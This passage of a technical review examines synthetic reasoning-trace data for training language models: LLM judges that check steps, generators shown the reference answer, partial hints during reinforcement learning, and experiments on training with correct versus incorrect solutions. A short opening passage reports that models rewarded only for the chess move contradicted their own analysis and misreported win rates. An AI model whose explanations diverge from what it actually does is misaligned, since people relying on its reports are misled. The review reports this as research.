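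| Model | Training | Found the best move | Error in claimed win rate | Followed its own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | fine-tuning only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| | then rewarded for the move | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| | then rewarded for move and claims | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | fine-tuning only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| | then rewarded for the move | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
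| | then rewarded for move and claims | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

Rewarding only the move made both models much better at chess but much worse at explaining it. The Llama model contradicted its own analysis in nearly 70% of positions. Checking the claims fixed the explanations but barely changed how often the models found the best move. The results were similar for a small Qwen model on GSM8K, where 90.5% of arithmetic steps were correct with the extra checks and 65.8% without them, while answer accuracy was 76.3% and 76.0%, respectively. On these tasks, a developer who cares only about answers would have little reason to add the checks.

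The method requires software that can check each claim, but it doesn't need a language model as a judge. No such software exists for differential diagnosis. For chess, the researchers had to design a format, write scoring rules for each kind of claim and run the Stockfish engine on every training position.

The remaining option is a language-model judge, which can read any solution. Wang, Singh and colleagues compared the cost of several arrangements of judges on 200 solutions to advanced competition problems in which people had marked the faulty steps. Their score combines the share of faulty steps that a judge flags with the share of good steps that it passes. Claude Opus 4.6 alone scored 73.7 and cost 39.6 cents per solution. A panel of three copies of gpt-oss-120b, which discussed their findings before giving a joint verdict, scored 82.3 and cost 6.2 cents. At that price, checking a set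 the size of DeepSeek-R1's 600,000 solutions would cost about $37,000, or more if the traces were longer. Both were less accurate on a second benchmark of long traces from several subjects, where the panel scored 61.5 and Opus scored 58.4.

Scores like these overstate how useful a judge is after an answer filter, because they include solutions with wrong answers. In the physics traces that Yeadon and colleagues collected, flaws were especially hard to find in solutions with correct answers. Eight judges, ranging in capability from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, caught about half of these flaws on average and flagged about a third of the traces without flaws.

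Giving the judges the reference answer did not help them find flawed reasoning behind correct answers. The share of errors they caught in those traces fell by 8 points, a change small enough to be chance. The share rose by 30 points in traces with wrong answers, but an answer filter would already have discarded those. When the researchers presented a trace's own wrong answer as the reference answer, judges passed the trace in 98 of the 177 cases where they had earlier pinpointed the first error. Since wrong reference answers are common in hard collections, a developer who adds a step check should probably hide the reference answer from it.

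By the purity formula, such a check should help more on hard problems than on easy ones. Suppose a judge catches 80% of unsound traces and wrongly rejects 20% of sound ones. On the hardest problem in the first table, with g = 0.05, it would raise purity from 29% to 62%, while the average judge in the physics study would raise it only to about 36%. On the easiest problem, the better judge would raise purity only from 98.8% to 99.7%, and the developer would lose a fifth of the sound solutions.

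## Showing the generator the reference answer

Checking the steps can only select from solutions the generator has already produced, and on the hardest problems it may never reach the reference answer. Instead of sampling thousands more attempts, developers often put the answer in the prompt and ask for a solution that reaches it. For example, if the prompt already says that Weng earned $10, the generator only has to explain how to get that amount.

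Zelikman and colleagues introduced this step in STaR and called it *rationalisation*. One of their examples asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. The prompt marked "grocery cart" as the correct option, and the model wrote an explanation that ended with that answer. They removed the hint before fine-tuning, so the training example looked as if the model had solved the problem unaided. They had tried sampling more varied attempts instead, but more of these reached the correct answer through bad reasoning, and training on them led to worse models.

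Rationalisation raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5%. On two-digit addition, accuracy went from under 1% to 32% after one round. On GSM8K, rationalisation raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%, and it took ten more rounds of training.

Zelikman and colleagues still discarded rationalised traces that ended in a wrong answer. But when the answer is in the prompt, a capable model can end any trace with it, so *g*, the chance that an unsound trace passes, approaches 1 and the filter hardly improves the odds that a passing trace is sound.

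### Two ways of conditioning on the answer

A student model gets only the problem at test time, so it samples its trace from P(trace | problem). A generator that also gets the reference answer samples from P(trace | problem, answer).

This difference alone doesn't explain why such traces might be bad training material, because an ordinary filter also selects for the answer. By Bayes' rule,

P(trace | problem, answer) = P(trace | problem) × P(answer | problem, trace) / P(answer | problem).

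The right-hand side is the distribution of traces that survive rejection sampling. If a generator followed this rule exactly, showing it the answer would produce the same distribution of traces as filtering, but faster.

But a language model doesn't perform this calculation when it reads an answer in its prompt. It writes the sort of text that tends to follow a known answer, which is often a justification. A justification can leave out the false starts and comparisons that a solver needs when the answer is unknown.

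### Changing only the prompt

The best evidence that this matters comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B attempt each mathematics problem in a set twice given only the problem, and twice given the reference answer as well and asked for reasoning that leads to it. They kept the first correct solution of each kind and used only the 935 problems that had both.

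They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of solutions. The generator, the problems, the answer filter and the training recipe were the same, so any difference between the students came from the prompt. The table shows each student's accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

| Test | Trained on traces written without the answer | Trained on traces written with the answer | Loss in points |
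|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500, all levels | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| MATH-500, Level 1 only | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.0 |
| MATH-500, Level 2 only | 98.1% | 84.1% | 14.1 |
| MATH-500, Level 3 only | 98.4% | 83.5% | 14.9 |
| MATH-500, Level 4 only | 95.6% | 74.2% | 21.4 |
| MATH-500, Level 5 only | 89.8% | 70.9% | 18.9 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training. Training on its own ordinary solutions left its score about the same, while training on solutions written with the answer visible reduced its accuracy by a sixth. The loss mostly grows with difficulty, although it is slightly smaller at Level 5 than at Level 4. The AIME figure comes from only 60 problems, but the loss was between 26 and 29 points in all three runs.

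Lee and colleagues found a similar effect in programming. Training on programs generated with a reference solution in the prompt lowered the score on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, by 9.5 points, even though every program in both training sets had passed its tests.

### The effect of stating the answer early

To see how the traces had changed, Lee and colleagues measured the *answer-first rate*, the share of traces that mention the reference answer within the first 20% of the reasoning. The rate was 26.6% when the generator wasn't shown the answer and 47.4% when it was. Even without the answer, the rate is well above zero, presumably because some problems are quick to solve and some answers are small numbers that would appear early anyway.

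The student trained on answer-shown traces also learned to state its answer early. On MATH-500 problems that both students and the original model solved, it stated its answer in the first 20% of the trace 45.2% of the time, compared with 35.8% for the other student. Part of this gap arises because its traces were longer, so the first 20% covered more text. Counting characters from the start instead shrank the gap to between 2 and 4 points.

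Length was another possible cause of the lost accuracy. The answer-shown traces had a median of 18,200 characters, compared with 24,700 for the ordinary traces, so the student might have learned to stop thinking too soon. Lee and colleagues tested this by cutting each ordinary trace to the length of its answer-shown counterpart while keeping the correct answer. A student trained on the shortened traces scored 95.0%, so the shorter length did not cause the loss.

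The student trained on the shorter traces, which were generated with the answer shown, wrote more at test time than the other student. It failed to give a readable answer within the token limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. Even on problems where both students answered, it was 9.5 points less accurate.

The researchers next split the 935 answer-shown traces into two groups by when they first mentioned the answer, and trained a student on each group. Because the groups contain different problems, the researchers also trained students on the ordinary traces for each group's problems. These are the MATH-500 scores from one run.

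| Problems, grouped by their answer-shown trace | Number | Trained on ordinary traces | Trained on answer-shown traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the first 20% | 438 | 94.0% | 64.2% |
| Answer later or never | 497 | 94.8% | 86.2% |

The early-answer traces lowered the score by 29.8 points and the late-answer traces by 8.6, a difference of 21.2. Over three runs, the difference averaged 16.9 points. Discarding the early-answer traces would therefore recover much of the loss, but not all of it.

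Lee and colleagues also deleted the single line that first stated the answer from each early-answer trace, typically 1.4% of the text. Training on the edited traces gave 88.8%, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 lost points. If the rest of each trace were only an empty justification, deleting one line should not have helped so much. Much of the harm seems to come from teaching the student to state an answer before working it out. When the student does this at test time, it has no reference answer to copy and has to guess.

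### Better instructions

The wording of the prompt matters more than whether it includes the answer. Lee and colleagues kept the answer visible but told the generator to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end. The student then scored 90.7% on MATH-500. By the published scores, this recovered 73% of the loss, though they put it at about two-thirds in the paper's text. Two other prompts were more neutral and did not ask the generator to argue toward the answer. With these, the student scored 93.7% and 94.3%, within about a point of its score when the generator was not shown the answer.

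Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had less success with a similar instruction in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They gave a model chat requests with their finished replies and asked it to write the reasoning that might have led to each reply. Telling it not to reveal the answer until the end made the traces share slightly fewer words with the reply. But seeing the reply reduced the model's uncertainty about each next token by about a tenth more than it did without the instruction, a sign that the reply was steering the writing more strongly. They suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid saying it.

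A two-step method did better. The generator first wrote an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio" in place of the actual number, and then wrote the full trace from the outline. Qwen3-8B scored 40.0% on the 2025 AIME after training on these traces, compared with 35.0% when the generator was told to hide the answer and 33.3% when it was given no special instruction. A version with a specially trained generator reached 44.2%.

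All of these scores are far below the 70.0% that Qwen3-8B scored before training. Much of that drop may have nothing to do with visible answers, because the training data contained little competition mathematics. No student trained on answer-blind traces took the same test, so the effect of visible answers can't be separated out. Peng and colleagues did make that comparison on a chat benchmark, where students trained on answer-blind traces scored only 1.2 points higher, 45.2 to 44.0. The two studies differ on how much an instruction can help, perhaps because a generator can ignore a short numerical answer more easily than a full written reply.

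Lee and colleagues found no reliable loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. The student trained on answer-shown traces scored 40.2% on GPQA and 54.0% on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, compared with 37.6% and 54.8% for the other student. They conclude that the harm is confined to tasks that require a derivation. This conclusion fits the medical experiment, in which a student's choices improved while its explanations got worse. But the GPQA scores look low. Lee and colleagues report 41.9% for the original Qwen3-8B, while Peng and colleagues report 58.1%. If the model did little reasoning on these tests, the results could not have revealed damage to its reasoning.

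### Weaker models and unsolved problems

Qwen3-8B had almost no room to improve on MATH-500, so the main experiment could show harm but hardly any benefit. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment on seven other models, each of which generated its own training traces. The table compares Qwen3-8B with three of those models.

| Model | Before training | Trained without the answer shown | Trained with the answer shown |
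|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.2% | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.6% | 89.6% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79.6% | 89.7% | 82.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77.8% | 65.8% | 64.6% |

Training on answer-shown traces still improved R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had room to improve, but it missed most of the possible gain. The Llama model lost accuracy whether or not the prompt used to generate the traces included the answer. Seeing the answer had barely changed how early the Llama model stated one in its traces, and the choice of prompt made little difference to the student trained on them.

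Across all eight models, the correlation between the rise in the answer-first rate and the loss in accuracy was 0.96. A developer can therefore sample a few traces with and without the answer and estimate the loss before training. But all eight models already solved more than three-quarters of MATH-500, so the results are weak evidence about models that fail most of their problems.

The choice of problems also limits the finding. All 935 had a correct solution written without the answer, and a developer who already has such a solution has no reason to show the generator the answer. For an unsolved problem, the alternative to a trace written with the answer shown is having no trace.

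Lee and colleagues came closer to this situation by copying STaR's method, using ordinary traces where the generator had succeeded and adding answer-shown traces only for the problems it had failed. The additions lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 95.2% to 91.2% and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's from 92.2% to 90.7%. These losses are much smaller than in the main experiment, but covering more problems still didn't make up for the harm from the added traces. Both students already scored above 90% without those traces, so a weaker student might have gained more from them.

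Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for that in *ExPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO, under which a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, and added a term that made the model imitate explanations it had written after seeing the answer. The resulting model solved 23% of Level 5 MATH problems at least once in four attempts, compared with 2% for GRPO alone and 12% when the model imitated expert solutions instead of its own explanations.

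Zhou and colleagues argue that a good example must make the correct answer more likely and be something the model might plausibly have written. Expert solutions often fail the second condition. The size of the gain is doubtful because the baseline looks too low. The untrained model reportedly solved only 4% of Level 5 problems in 64 attempts, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Yadav and colleagues trained got 12% to 15% of its Level 5 problems right.

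The results do not necessarily contradict those of Lee and colleagues. In reinforcement learning, the model also practises without seeing the answer, and it is penalised when it guesses early and gets the answer wrong. Fine-tuning only on traces generated with the answer shown does not include this penalty.

### Revealing part of a solution

When a problem comes with a full reference solution, a developer can show the model only the beginning. The model still has to find the rest, so checking the final answer remains a useful test. Suppose a problem needs two insights and a model finds each one 1% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 10,000 attempts, but about once in 100 if the prompt supplies the first insight.

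In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) use this argument to justify giving hints during reinforcement learning. They selected problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model almost never solved and added the first half of a solution to each prompt, then cut the hint to a quarter of the solution. The model's score on the 2025 AIME, tested without hints, rose from 49.5% to 62.3%. A version trained with the half-length hints throughout reached 59.4%, so shortening the hints was worthwhile. Some of the overall gain presumably came from the extra reinforcement learning.

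Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, compared hints with ordinary reinforcement learning. They chose problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct essentially never solved in up to 128 attempts, and trained it on a mixture of the original problems and versions that began with a short piece of a human solution. The model had to continue from the human text but not imitate it. Without hints, it then solved 10% more of the hard training problems than a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Adding easier problems instead of hints didn't help, because training kept improving the model on problems it could already solve.

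A model trained with hints still has to work without them, so the mismatch between training and test conditions remains. Developers have tried several ways to reduce it:

- *Less help over time.* *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Baidu added the start of a reasoning trace to hard problems and shortened it as its model improved.
- *Help only after failure.* In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), the model sees the first part of a solution only if all its unaided attempts failed. The method then compares the guided attempt with the unaided ones, since a hint doesn't always help.
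- *Hints chosen for transfer.* *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints from a failed attempt and the reference solution. Part of a hint's score depends on whether the learning should carry over to the problem without it.
- *A mathematical correction.* *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) uses hints to produce attempts but updates the model as if it had seen only the original problem. It corrects for the difference by importance sampling, which in its basic form weights an attempt *y* by P(y | problem) / P(y | problem, hint). An attempt that would be very unlikely without the hint then counts for little.

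The benefit can be small when few problems need help. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) found that a vision-language model failed all four attempts at 25.6% of about 8,000 training problems. Training with partial solutions raised the model's average benchmark score from 79.41 to 80.13.

Partial hints require a worked solution, and many problem sets supply only an answer. A correct trace from the generator can serve instead, if enough sampling finds one. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, collected one such trace per hard problem by rejection sampling with a Llama model. They then compared fine-tuning the model on these traces before reinforcement learning with using the traces' opening sections as starting points during reinforcement learning. In the second approach, they did not train the model to reproduce the opening sections.

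The second method reached the same training reward with half the compute, even counting the search for the traces, and its final accuracy on the original problems was more than three times as high. Fine-tuning on so few traces had made the model's attempts too similar, so it was less able to discover anything new. For very hard problems, a correct solution that passes the filter may be more useful as a starting point than as an example to copy.

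## Whether filtering improves the trained model

Filtering is worthwhile only if student models learn less from the solutions it discards than from the ones it keeps. Researchers test this fourth premise by training identical student models, with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, on kept, rejected or unfiltered solutions and comparing their scores. In several of these experiments, the models trained on rejected solutions did about as well as the others, or better, even though this premise seems the safest of the four.

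### Programs that failed their tests

Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning*, had DeepSeek-R1 write solutions, with reasoning, to programming-contest problems. For 445,618 of these solutions, the problems came with tests, so the researchers could check which ones passed. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on all 445,618, another on the 151,251 that passed, and a third on an equal number that failed. The table shows how often each trained model solved problems from two contest sets in a single attempt.

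| Training set | Solutions | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
| Failed the tests | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

For a developer who already has the 445,618 solutions, applying this filter makes the trained model worse, lowering its score by 7.1 points on LiveCodeBench and 1.3 on CodeContests. Some of that loss probably comes from having only a third as much training data. The comparison doesn't include a student trained on a random 151,251 of the unfiltered solutions, which would have shown how much.

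The amount of data can't explain why training on failing programs worked better than training on passing ones, since the two sets are the same size. Ahmad and colleagues found that the failing programs used to train the third student came from harder problems. Harder problems may have helped more than wrong programs hurt, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. When the researchers enlarged their dataset in stages, the biggest gains came from adding new, varied and difficult problems. They did not apply the test filter to the final dataset of 736,712 solutions.

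### How difficulty gets mixed up with correctness

The same problem affects any experiment that samples solutions and sorts them by whether they are correct. Equal numbers of attempts at every problem fill the correct pile with solutions to easy problems, and they also fill the incorrect pile with solutions to hard ones. If the solve rates have mean *m* and variance *V*, the average solve rate behind the solutions in the correct pile is higher than in the incorrect pile by

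V / [m(1 − m)].

If half the problems in a set have a solve rate of 90% and the other half 10%, solutions in the correct pile come from problems with an average solve rate of 82%, and those in the incorrect pile from problems with an average of 18%. The solve rates have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16, so the difference between the two averages is 0.16 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64. The two piles come from equally hard problems, on average, only if every problem has the same solve rate.

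To isolate the effect of correctness, an experiment needs one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, so it can only use problems that the generator sometimes solves and sometimes fails. But a developer who filters a real pool also ends up with easier problems. A comparison that removes this shift in difficulty leaves out part of the filter's effect and would make the filter look better than it is for that developer.

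### Filters compared with random selection

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) included the random baseline that the programming experiment lacked. The project's first large dataset kept only solutions that matched a reference answer or passed tests. The team later ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build such a dataset, including several on filtering answers.

For each of these, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 63,200 solutions. The researchers applied a filter, sampled 31,600 of the remaining solutions and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. The table shows the students' average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with standard errors of about one point.

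| How the researchers chose the solutions | Solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 63,200 | 65.6% |
| At random | 31,600 | 64.8% |
| Dropped those with long paragraphs | 31,600 | 64.5% |
| Kept the shortest | 31,600 | 63.7% |
| Dropped those not in English | 31,600 | 63.1% |
| Kept those that a GPT model verified | 31,600 | 61.4% |

No filter beat random selection. The GPT check, the closest of them to a correctness filter, did worst, scoring 3.4 points below random selection. Chance would not usually produce a gap that large, though one poor result is less surprising when several filters are tested. In programming and science, some filters did better than others, but not by enough to justify discarding data. Guha and colleagues dropped answer filtering altogether.

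None of the filters in the table compares a solution with a reference answer. A GPT model that checks solutions without a reference answer may reject correct solutions to hard problems, as the verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey did. The results are therefore better evidence against filtering by a model's judgment than against filtering by reliable reference answers.

Other choices made more difference than filtering. Keeping the questions that a language model rated hardest, or that drew the longest responses, raised scores by 4% in mathematics and 6% in programming compared with choosing questions at random. Replacing DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B as the generator raised the student's mathematics score from 64.8% to 71.6%, although QwQ-32B does worse than DeepSeek-R1 on several benchmarks. This suggests that the correctness of a trace's answer is not what matters most for training.

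### Training only on wrong answers in mathematics

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) challenge the fourth premise most directly in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They had Qwen3-4B make 16 attempts at each of 3,000 mathematics problems. Of the 48,000 attempts, 22,222 reached the reference answer and 25,778 did not. They trained separate copies of four models on each set and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks.

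| Student | Before training | Trained on correct traces | Trained on incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

Across these runs and a second set with a different loss function, the students trained on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of the others. This ratio overstates how much they learned, because the untrained models would already reach about 45%. A better measure is their improvement over the untrained models, which was 94.7% of the improvement the others made.

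Yu and colleagues split the pool by whether the answer was correct, without matching the two sets for difficulty. The incorrect set therefore has a higher proportion of hard problems, and it is also 16% larger. Both differences could have helped the student models trained on it.

Even so, students trained on correct traces scored slightly higher in mathematics. The researchers repeated the comparison with a different generator, with much longer traces and with science training questions. In 13 of the 14 comparisons, including these, the student trained on correct traces had the higher mathematics average, by 0.8 points on average. The comparisons share students and benchmarks, so they are not independent, but the pattern suggests that correctness helps a little. On tests of science, programming and general knowledge, the two kinds of student usually scored within about a point of each other,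 and neither was consistently ahead.

### Learning how to reason

Yu and colleagues explain these results with their behavioural hypothesis. They propose that a student mainly learns how to organise a long solution by breaking the problem down, connecting the steps and continuing to the end, using facts it already knows.

One of their examples shows how much of a wrong solution can be worth imitating. The problem asks for the product

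8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004.

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving 2008/4 = 502. The incorrect trace rewrites each factor as (k + 1)/k, writes out the product and cancels the terms, but it starts from k = 2 instead of k = 1 and gets 503/2. A student trained to imitate this trace is therefore trained on a sound method with one error.

Three further results support the hypothesis. First, Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy rose even on the problems for which its training data had wrong answers, from 13.1% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% for the student trained on correct traces. If Qwen3-4B-Base had mostly memorised those wrong answers, its accuracy should have fallen.

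Second, students improved after training only on problems they could already solve. The researchers selected problems that a student had answered correctly in at least seven of eight attempts, which left 444 problems for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base. They collected enough traces on these problems to match the size of the earlier training sets. Although these students had almost no new answers to learn, they improved about as much as students trained on 3,000 random problems.

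Third, the number of different problems hardly mattered. The researchers spread 64,000 attempts over anywhere from 500 to 16,000 problems and kept the correct solutions. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 43.8% with either 500 or 16,000 problems, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base did slightly better with 500.

The scores over repeated attempts also fit this account. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base got 19.1% of its individual attempts right but solved 62.8% of problems at least once in 16 attempts. Training on correct traces more than doubled its accuracy on individual attempts, but raised the share of problems solved at least once only to 69.6%. Training on incorrect traces raised that share to 69.5%. The student could already solve most of these problems, and training mostly made it solve them more reliably.

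This also limits how widely the finding applies. Three of the four students in the table are base models, which are trained to continue text but have had little or no training in answering questions. Part of their improvement may come from learning to work through a problem and state a final answer in the expected form, which they can learn as well from wrong solutions as from right ones. A student that already does this has less to gain from imitating either kind.

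The results on problem variety suggest that losing problems to a filter may harm the trained model less than the coverage calculations imply. A filter removes mainly hard problems, whereas a random set of five hundred still includes some, but the students trained only on easy problems also did well. Difficulty is therefore a less likely explanation for how well students did when trained on incorrect traces, because these students seem to have learned little from hard problems that they could not learn from easy ones. Tong and colleagues, by contrast, found that extra solutions to hard problems raised scores on competition mathematics. Their solutions were ordinary short derivations, and all the students they compared were trained on correct answers.

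### Tasks on which correct solutions win

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) came closer to matching the correct and incorrect sets for difficulty. The researchers generated 64 solutions to each training problem with Gemma-2-27B-IT, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution per problem where they could. For MATH, this gave 5,809 correct and 6,076 incorrect solutions to 7,500 problems, so at least 4,385 problems appear in both sets. The incorrect set is still somewhat harder because of the problems that appear in only one set.

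The paper is best known for its finding that incorrect model-written solutions can be better training material than correct human-written ones. That finding matters to a developer choosing between people and models as authors. The table gives scores for Gemma-2-2B, and the difference between its last two columns measures the value of a filter. The MATH scores are averages over five runs.

| Task | Solutions per set | Human solutions | Incorrect model solutions | Correct model solutions |
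|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 594 | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 354 | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| MATH | about 6,000 | 16.2% | 18.3% | 22.3% |
| Countdown | 7,131 | none available | 16% | 36% |

Training on correct solutions works better than training on incorrect ones on three of the four tasks. The exception is GSM8K, where the two sets are poorly matched. The generator produced incorrect solutions to only 594 GSM8K problems. The researchers compared these with correct solutions to 594 problems chosen at random from the 6,913 it had solved, so the incorrect set again had the harder problems. On MBPP, where 250 of the 354 problems appear in both sets, all three student models scored 2 to 6 points higher when trained on correct solutions.

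The gap is by far the largest on Countdown, where the task is to combine three or four given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. For example, a correct solution for making 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86 is 86 − 50 + 63 − 42. The published incorrect solution starts from 63 − 6 = 57, never produces the 6, and ends with an expression that equals 31. All three students scored 34% to 38% after training on correct solutions and 16% to 21% after training on incorrect ones.

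This makes sense if a student has to learn how to search until it reaches the target. A wrong Countdown solution demonstrates a failed search, whereas the wrong solution to the product problem still demonstrates a method that works. The students also scored 0% on Countdown before training when the prompt contained no examples, so they had little existing skill to organise. They still learned something from incorrect Countdown solutions.

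Chandra and colleagues also tested how bad a solution has to be before it does harm. They asked the generator for solutions in which every step was wrong. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons are needed for 4 gallons. The answer is 3, but the flawed solution multiplies the ratio of lemons to gallons by the square root of 24, later divides by a cube root, and gets 9.26. The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B on a mix of such solutions and correct ones.

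| Share of deliberately flawed solutions | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Training only on nonsense solutions left the model worse than before training, when it scored 12% without examples in the prompt. The student trained on ordinary incorrect solutions scored 19%, about the same as the one trained on a mixture with a quarter nonsense. Correctness clearly matters, but a wrong final answer is a poor sign of how much is wrong with a solution. When the researchers read 20 incorrect solutions from two generators, they found only minor problems in 13. Of 20 solutions with correct answers, six had faulty reasoning. The solutions that an answer-only filter keeps and those it rejects therefore differ less in the quality of their reasoning than their labels suggest.

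### When the rejected solutions may be correct

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, report that training on incorrect traces can work much better than training on correct ones when students are tested outside the subject of the training problems. They had Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems and built equal-sized sets of correct and incorrect traces, with about 3,600 in each. They left out traces longer than 8,192 tokens so that every trace had a complete argument. The table shows the average scores of students trained on each set on four mathematics benchmarks and three tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

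| Student | Mathematics, correct traces | Mathematics, incorrect traces | General tests, correct traces | General tests, incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6% | 37.2% | 41.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2% | 63.8% | 65.9% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 20.5% | 36.7% | 51.1% |

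There is no reliable winner in the mathematics columns. One of the benchmarks has only 40 problems, and each student attempted each problem once. At 14 billion parameters, five of those problems account for most of the gap. At 32 billion, the gap is reversed, and four problems account for all of it. On the general tests, the differences are 10 to 15 points for every student, which is far too large and consistent to be noise.

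Tian and colleagues argue that correct solutions resemble one another, so the student quickly learns their patterns and overfits, while mistakes vary more, which slows overfitting. In their experiments, the training loss fell more gradually on incorrect traces. Students trained on those traces also used words such as "maybe", "wait" and "but" more often, which the researchers interpret as a sign of wider exploration.

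Their own check of the data raises serious doubt about this explanation. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify the main error in each of the 3,660 incorrect mathematics traces. In 2,599 cases (71%), it attributed the error to a wrong reference answer or to the marking software misreading the model's answer. Gemini will have made mistakes, but if it was even roughly right, most of the "incorrect" traces were correct. The experiment would then mainly compare two sets of correct solutions, one to problems with good reference answers and the other to problems with bad ones.

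Something other than correctness must then explain the large gap on the general tests, and the particular set of correct traces is a plausible explanation. After training on that set, Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the same model scored 50.6% after training on correct mathematics traces and 48.7% after training on incorrect ones. Tian and colleagues trained for 20 passes over the data instead of three, which might have caused more overfitting. But the gap on MMLU-Pro was already 14 points after five passes, so the longer training is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

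Tian and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions from MMLU, where Gemini classified only 23% of the incorrect traces as marking errors. All four Qwen students scored 2 to 5 points higher on the general tests when trained on correct traces rather than incorrect ones. Incorrect traces still gave better results on mathematics, by 2 points on average, but not for the two largest students. The case for keeping only correct traces is therefore stronger when the labels are more reliable.

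### What could reconcile the results

The student's size is one possible explanation, since a larger model might be better at picking out the useful parts of a flawed solution. Tian and colleagues also trained students on a balanced mixture of correct and incorrect traces. The table shows how many points higher each student scored in the subject it trained on when it used correct traces alone instead of the mixture.

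| Student | Mathematics | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.9 | +2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.3 | +4.0 |

As students get larger, the benefit of filtering shrinks in mathematics but mostly grows on MMLU. The MMLU results deserve more weight because MMLU's labels are better, and they suggest that wrong solutions harm strong students more. But with only one training run per student, neither trend is well established, and size alone does not explain why the studies disagree.

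In theory, it should matter much more whether the solutions come from a stronger teacher or from the student itself. Let p(y) be the student's probability of writing solution *y* to a problem, and let ∇log p(y) be the change to its parameters that makes *y* more likely. If the student trains on its own unfiltered samples, the average change at the first step is

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0,

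because the probabilities always add up to 1. On average, then, the student learns nothing from imitating itself. If the sum includes only correct solutions, it equals the gradient of the solve rate, so training on them makes the student more likely to solve the problem. The sum over incorrect solutions is the exact opposite and makes the student less likely to solve it. In self-training, all of the useful signal comes from the filter. With a stronger teacher, the samples do not come from *p*, the sum is no longer zero, and the student can learn from the way the teacher writes even when the teacher is wrong.

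The experiments support this only in part. When Chandra and colleagues trained three models on their own solutions to MATH problems, all three scored higher with correct solutions than with incorrect ones (19% and 15% for Gemma-2-2B, 23% and 20% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 55% and 54% for Qwen2.5-1.5B). But Gemma's gap of 4 points is no larger than its gap with solutions from the 27-billion-parameter teacher. The calculation describes only the first step of training on samples drawn exactly from *p*, whereas the researchers sampled at a lower temperature and trained for ten passes. They also report each student's best score during training, so any later decline would not appear.

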